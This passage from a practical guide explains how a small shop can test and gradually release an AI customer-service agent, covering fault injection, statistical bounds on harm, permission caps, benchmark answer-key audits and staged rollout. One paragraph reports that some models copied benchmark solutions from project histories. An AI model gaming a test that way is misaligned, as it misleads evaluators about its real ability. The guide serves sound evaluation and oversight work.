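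The suite has 12 fault types with ten scenarios each. The best of the five agents tested used DeepSeek V4 Pro and passed 105 of the 120 scenarios (88%). The weakest used Llama and passed 77 (64%). A third of the scenarios are deliberate attacks, which both agents mostly resisted. The gap was much wider on the 80 accidental faults, where the DeepSeek agent passed 68 (85%) and the Llama agent passed 39 (49%). All five agents did worst when they received bad data without an error message. For example, when asked for India's current population, three of them gave the figure from the 2011 census.

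The table shows how many of ten scenarios Llama passed with different remedies.

| Fault | No remedy | Retry | All remedies together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 3 | 10 | 6 |
| Denied permission | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| Stale data | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Empty result without an error | 1 | 2 | 7 |

The result for denied permissions is misleading. A real service would refuse the second request too, but AgentCheck changes only one response, so the retry succeeded. A deployer who copies the method should make persistent faults affect every later call. Small differences also mean little with ten scenarios per fault. Without a remedy, Llama passed 5 of the denied-permission scenarios in the main comparison and only 3 in this one.

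*AgentCheck* states that a confirmed fix applies only to one fault in one scenario and doesn't show that the agent is safe in general. It injects one fault at a time, so it wouldn't cover the lamp shop's third test, in which the refund and the status lookup both fail.

### Making the tests part of each release

Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, publishes advice on running such tests routinely. AWS's *AGENTOPS01-BP03 Develop test scenarios that accurately capture failures of dependent components* sorts failures into three categories and recommends a named owner for each:

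- Failures of a tool, data source or model, such as a timeout. These are the easiest to test.
- Breakdowns between agents, such as a lost or duplicated message. The lamp shop has only one agent, but it can still test what happens when a handover to a clerk goes astray.
- Disruptions to the business process, such as a late approval or a supplier that changes its input format. AWS considers these the most often missed, because every system may still be responding normally.

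AWS recommends running the test suite after every change that affects the agent's behaviour, blocking the release if fault handling has got worse, adding a test after each incident, and reviewing the suite every quarter. This advice is sensible, but AWS gives no evidence of how many accidents it prevents and recommends its own services for much of the work. A small company can start by writing a simple fault injector or using AgentCheck, which is free.

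A strict gate would also block good releases. If an agent passes each of 60 tests 99% of the time, it passes all 60 in only 55% of attempts (0.99^60). The shop could block a release for any forbidden action but judge the other scores against the previous version's results over several runs. It should also track progress on a fixed set of tests, because each difficult test it adds after an incident will lower the overall pass rate even if the agent hasn't changed.

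### What 300 clean runs can prove

Suppose an agent takes no harmful action in 300 test runs. If its true rate of harmful actions is p, and the runs are independent, the chance of such a result is (1 − p)^300. That chance is 5% when p is about 1%. A higher rate would have produced at least one harmful action in more than 95% of such tests, so 1% is the 95% upper bound. For n clean runs:

**upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 / n**

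At a company with 20,000 tasks a month, an agent that took no harmful actions in 300 test runs could still take up to 200 a month.

| Clean runs | Upper bound on the rate | Harmful actions in 20,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 590 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 200 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 60 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 20 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 2 |

Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that the 1% bound requires 299 runs, and traces the method to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Kaur works for a security company and writes about deliberate attacks, but the same arithmetic applies to accidents.

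A bad agent can often pass a small test. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), a study of robot skills, points out that a skill with a 1% safety failure rate has a 37% chance of completing 100 runs without a safety failure. Good skills can also fail by bad luck. After rerunning four borderline skills 300 times each, the researchers concluded that one of the rejections was probably due to chance.

To establish the 1% bound, the shop needs 299 runs if the agent takes no harmful actions, 473 if it takes one, and 628 if it takes two. *CORE-RL* (2026) gives similar figures for a looser standard, a 5% rate at 90% confidence, which takes 45 clean runs, or 77 with one failure. The shop has to choose the number of runs before it starts, because the stated confidence no longer holds if it keeps adding runs until the result looks good. If it changes the agent to fix the fault, it has to start counting again.

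The formula also assumes the runs are independent. If the shop runs 30 tasks ten times each, and the harm depends mostly on the task, it has tested closer to 30 cases than 300, and the upper bound is about 9.5%. *Task Success Is Not Enough* accounts for this by treating its 47 templates, rather than the 201 tasks made from them, as the independent units in its statistics.

The tests must also resemble the agent's actual work. If all 300 runs contained an injected fault, the 1% bound applies only to tasks with faults. If faults occur in 5% of the company's 20,000 monthly tasks, the bound allows up to 10 harmful actions a month across those 1,000 tasks. The other 19,000 tasks need a separate test.

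### Why rare, severe damage needs hard limits

The shop would need about 30,000 clean runs to show that the chance of the $1 million loss in the earlier example is at most 1 in 10,000 per task. It would have to repeat them all after changing models.

Kaur's calculations show that a clean test provides little information about rare events. Suppose an agent completes 520 runs without causing harm. That result is about 14 times as likely if its rate of harm is 0.5% as if it is 1%, which is strong evidence for the lower rate. But the result is only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%, so the test barely distinguishes between agents with these two rates, even though one is twice as dangerous.

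A permission is much easier to test because the shop can leave the model out. A tester sends a $51 refund request using the agent's credential. If the payment service rejects it because of the $50 cap, it will reject the next one too, unless somebody changes the setting. In an afternoon, the tester can also try a second refund on the same order, a deletion, an expired credential, and 11 refunds of $50 sent from several copies of the agent at once.

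Staging may have different permissions from production. For example, the sandboxes in *SABER* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents, don't fully reproduce cloud permissions or the rights of multiple users. The shop should therefore repeat the permission tests in production on something harmless, such as an empty storage volume created for the purpose.

An agent with limits still needs the other tests, because it can make frequent small mistakes within those limits. A few hundred runs are enough to detect them.

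### Checking the test itself

A test that isn't properly isolated can cause an accident, as Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations did. Before each series of tests, somebody should log in to the test machine and try to reach the internet, the live payment service and an outside email address. All three attempts should fail. Each run should also start from a fresh copy of the data, because a refund left over from one run can change the right answer in the next.

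Tests also need to keep the answers out of the agent's reach. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, because some models had copied solutions from the projects' recorded histories. The lamp shop would make the same mistake if it built a test from an old ticket and left the clerk's note "refunded $50" in the copied order record, where the agent could read the answer.

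Errors in answer keys are common, even in widely used tests. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench because a 2025 audit by Cuadron and colleagues had found errors in the other 24. Kirgis and colleagues did their own audit before learning of that one and found errors in 25 tasks. Nine had expected answers that contradicted the airline's written policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. When they removed the faulty tasks, the average rate of success on all five of five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

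Programming tests have similar problems. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 59.4% of 138 audited problems had serious flaws. One test rejected correct programs unless they named a function `get_annotation`, a name the task never mentioned. The auditors chose problems that OpenAI's o3 model didn't consistently solve, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to all 500 problems in the set. They found about 82 flawed problems, which means at least 16% of the full set is flawed.

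OpenAI then recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Reviews assisted by AI agents found 200 broken tasks, and human engineers found 249. OpenAI has an interest in blaming the tests when its models fail, but the audit also found tests that accepted incomplete work. The human engineers named this as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks.

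If the lamp shop's own answer key is wrong, it may reject a good agent or rewrite the instructions until the agent repeats the mistake. Three quick trials will expose many of the errors:

- Carry out the expected solution exactly. It should pass. In *Veritas* (2026), a study of automatic grading, the official solutions to 22 of 66 tasks in a benchmark called Terminal-Bench failed their own tests in the researchers' set-up.
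- Do nothing. This should fail. On 24 airline tasks in τ²-bench, a related set of customer-service tasks, the official solution changes nothing in the database, so the grader that *Veritas* examined could not distinguish a correct run from an idle one.
- Make one deliberate mistake, such as refunding the wrong order. This should fail too.

Sometimes the agent should leave the database unchanged, for instance when a customer asks for a refund that the rules forbid. The test then has to check what the agent told the customer as well as the database. Kirgis and colleagues also looked for tasks that almost every agent failed, particularly those where stronger agents failed more often than weaker ones. This pattern suggests that the answer key is wrong.

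### Release in four stages

Even a good test leaves out some of what happens in live work, so the shop should give the agent more freedom in stages. Rabanser and colleagues suggest minimum scores for moving an agent from a pilot into production, and stricter requirements as it gains autonomy. They don't set the numbers. The lamp shop might choose these, after the agent has passed its tests in staging:

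| Stage | What the agent may do | Move forward if | Move back if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe only | Read live tickets and draft actions, which the harness records but doesn't send | No forbidden action in 300 drafts, and at least 95% are correct | Return to staging after any forbidden draft |
| Propose | Send an action once a clerk approves it | No forbidden action in 300 proposals, and the clerks catch at least 9 of 10 planted mistakes | Any forbidden proposal |
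| Act on a few cases | Handle 5% of tickets alone, with a cap of $100 a day | No forbidden action in 300 tasks, and at most three wrong outcomes | Any forbidden action, or a fourth wrong outcome |
| Act widely | Handle all tickets, with a cap of $500 a day | Does not apply | Any forbidden action, or 12 reversals in a week |

At the first stage, the agent never sees the result of its proposed action, so the drafts show little about later steps, which the staging tests have to cover. Someone should also review each disagreement between the agent and the clerk, since the clerk may have made the mistake.

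The mistakes planted at the second stage test whether the clerks catch bad proposals. In Anthropic's experiment, most people approved a dangerous command, so a low rejection rate could mean either that the agent makes few mistakes or that the clerks aren't reading its proposals. The harness must block the planted actions even if a clerk approves them.

At the third stage, the shop should choose the 5% at random. If it gives the agent only easy tickets, the results won't apply to harder ones. With 1,000 tickets a week, 5% is 50, so 300 tasks take six weeks. A person should check every one, which is feasible at this scale.

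At the last stage, the shop can count how often clerks reverse the agent's actions. If they normally reverse five a week, random variation alone would produce 12 or more in only about one week in 180, so a week with 12 is a good reason to act. Clerks can only reverse mistakes that someone notices, so a clerk should also check 50 randomly chosen closed tickets each week.

Any clerk on duty should be able to move the agent back a stage immediately, but moving it forward should require approval from the person responsible for the agent. The harness should enforce the stage by changing the agent's credentials, not just its instructions.

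### When to test again

Test results apply to a particular combination of model, harness, tools and data. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-RISK*, point out that old logs stop being representative if a tool changes, if the software that runs the model changes, or if the supplier puts a different model behind the same name. The lamp shop could use these rules:

- After a change of model, run the whole suite and return to the "propose" stage. The 300 clean runs of the old model don't count for the new one.
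- After a change to the agent's instructions or harness, including its retry rules, run the whole suite and return to acting on a few cases.
- After a change to a tool, its description or its data format, rerun every task that uses the tool, with and without faults.
- After a change to a credential or cap, repeat the direct permission tests.
- After an accident, add a test that reproduces it, and confirm that the test fails before the repair and passes afterwards.

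Suppliers don't always announce changes. Where possible, the shop should request a dated version of the model instead of a name that always points to the latest one. It can also run the same 20 tasks in staging every night. If the agent normally completes 90% of them, the shop could raise an alarm whenever it completes 14 or fewer. This threshold would cause a false alarm about once in 90 nights and detect a fall to 60% on 87% of nights. It would usually miss a fall to 85%, so the weekly check of closed tickets has to continue.
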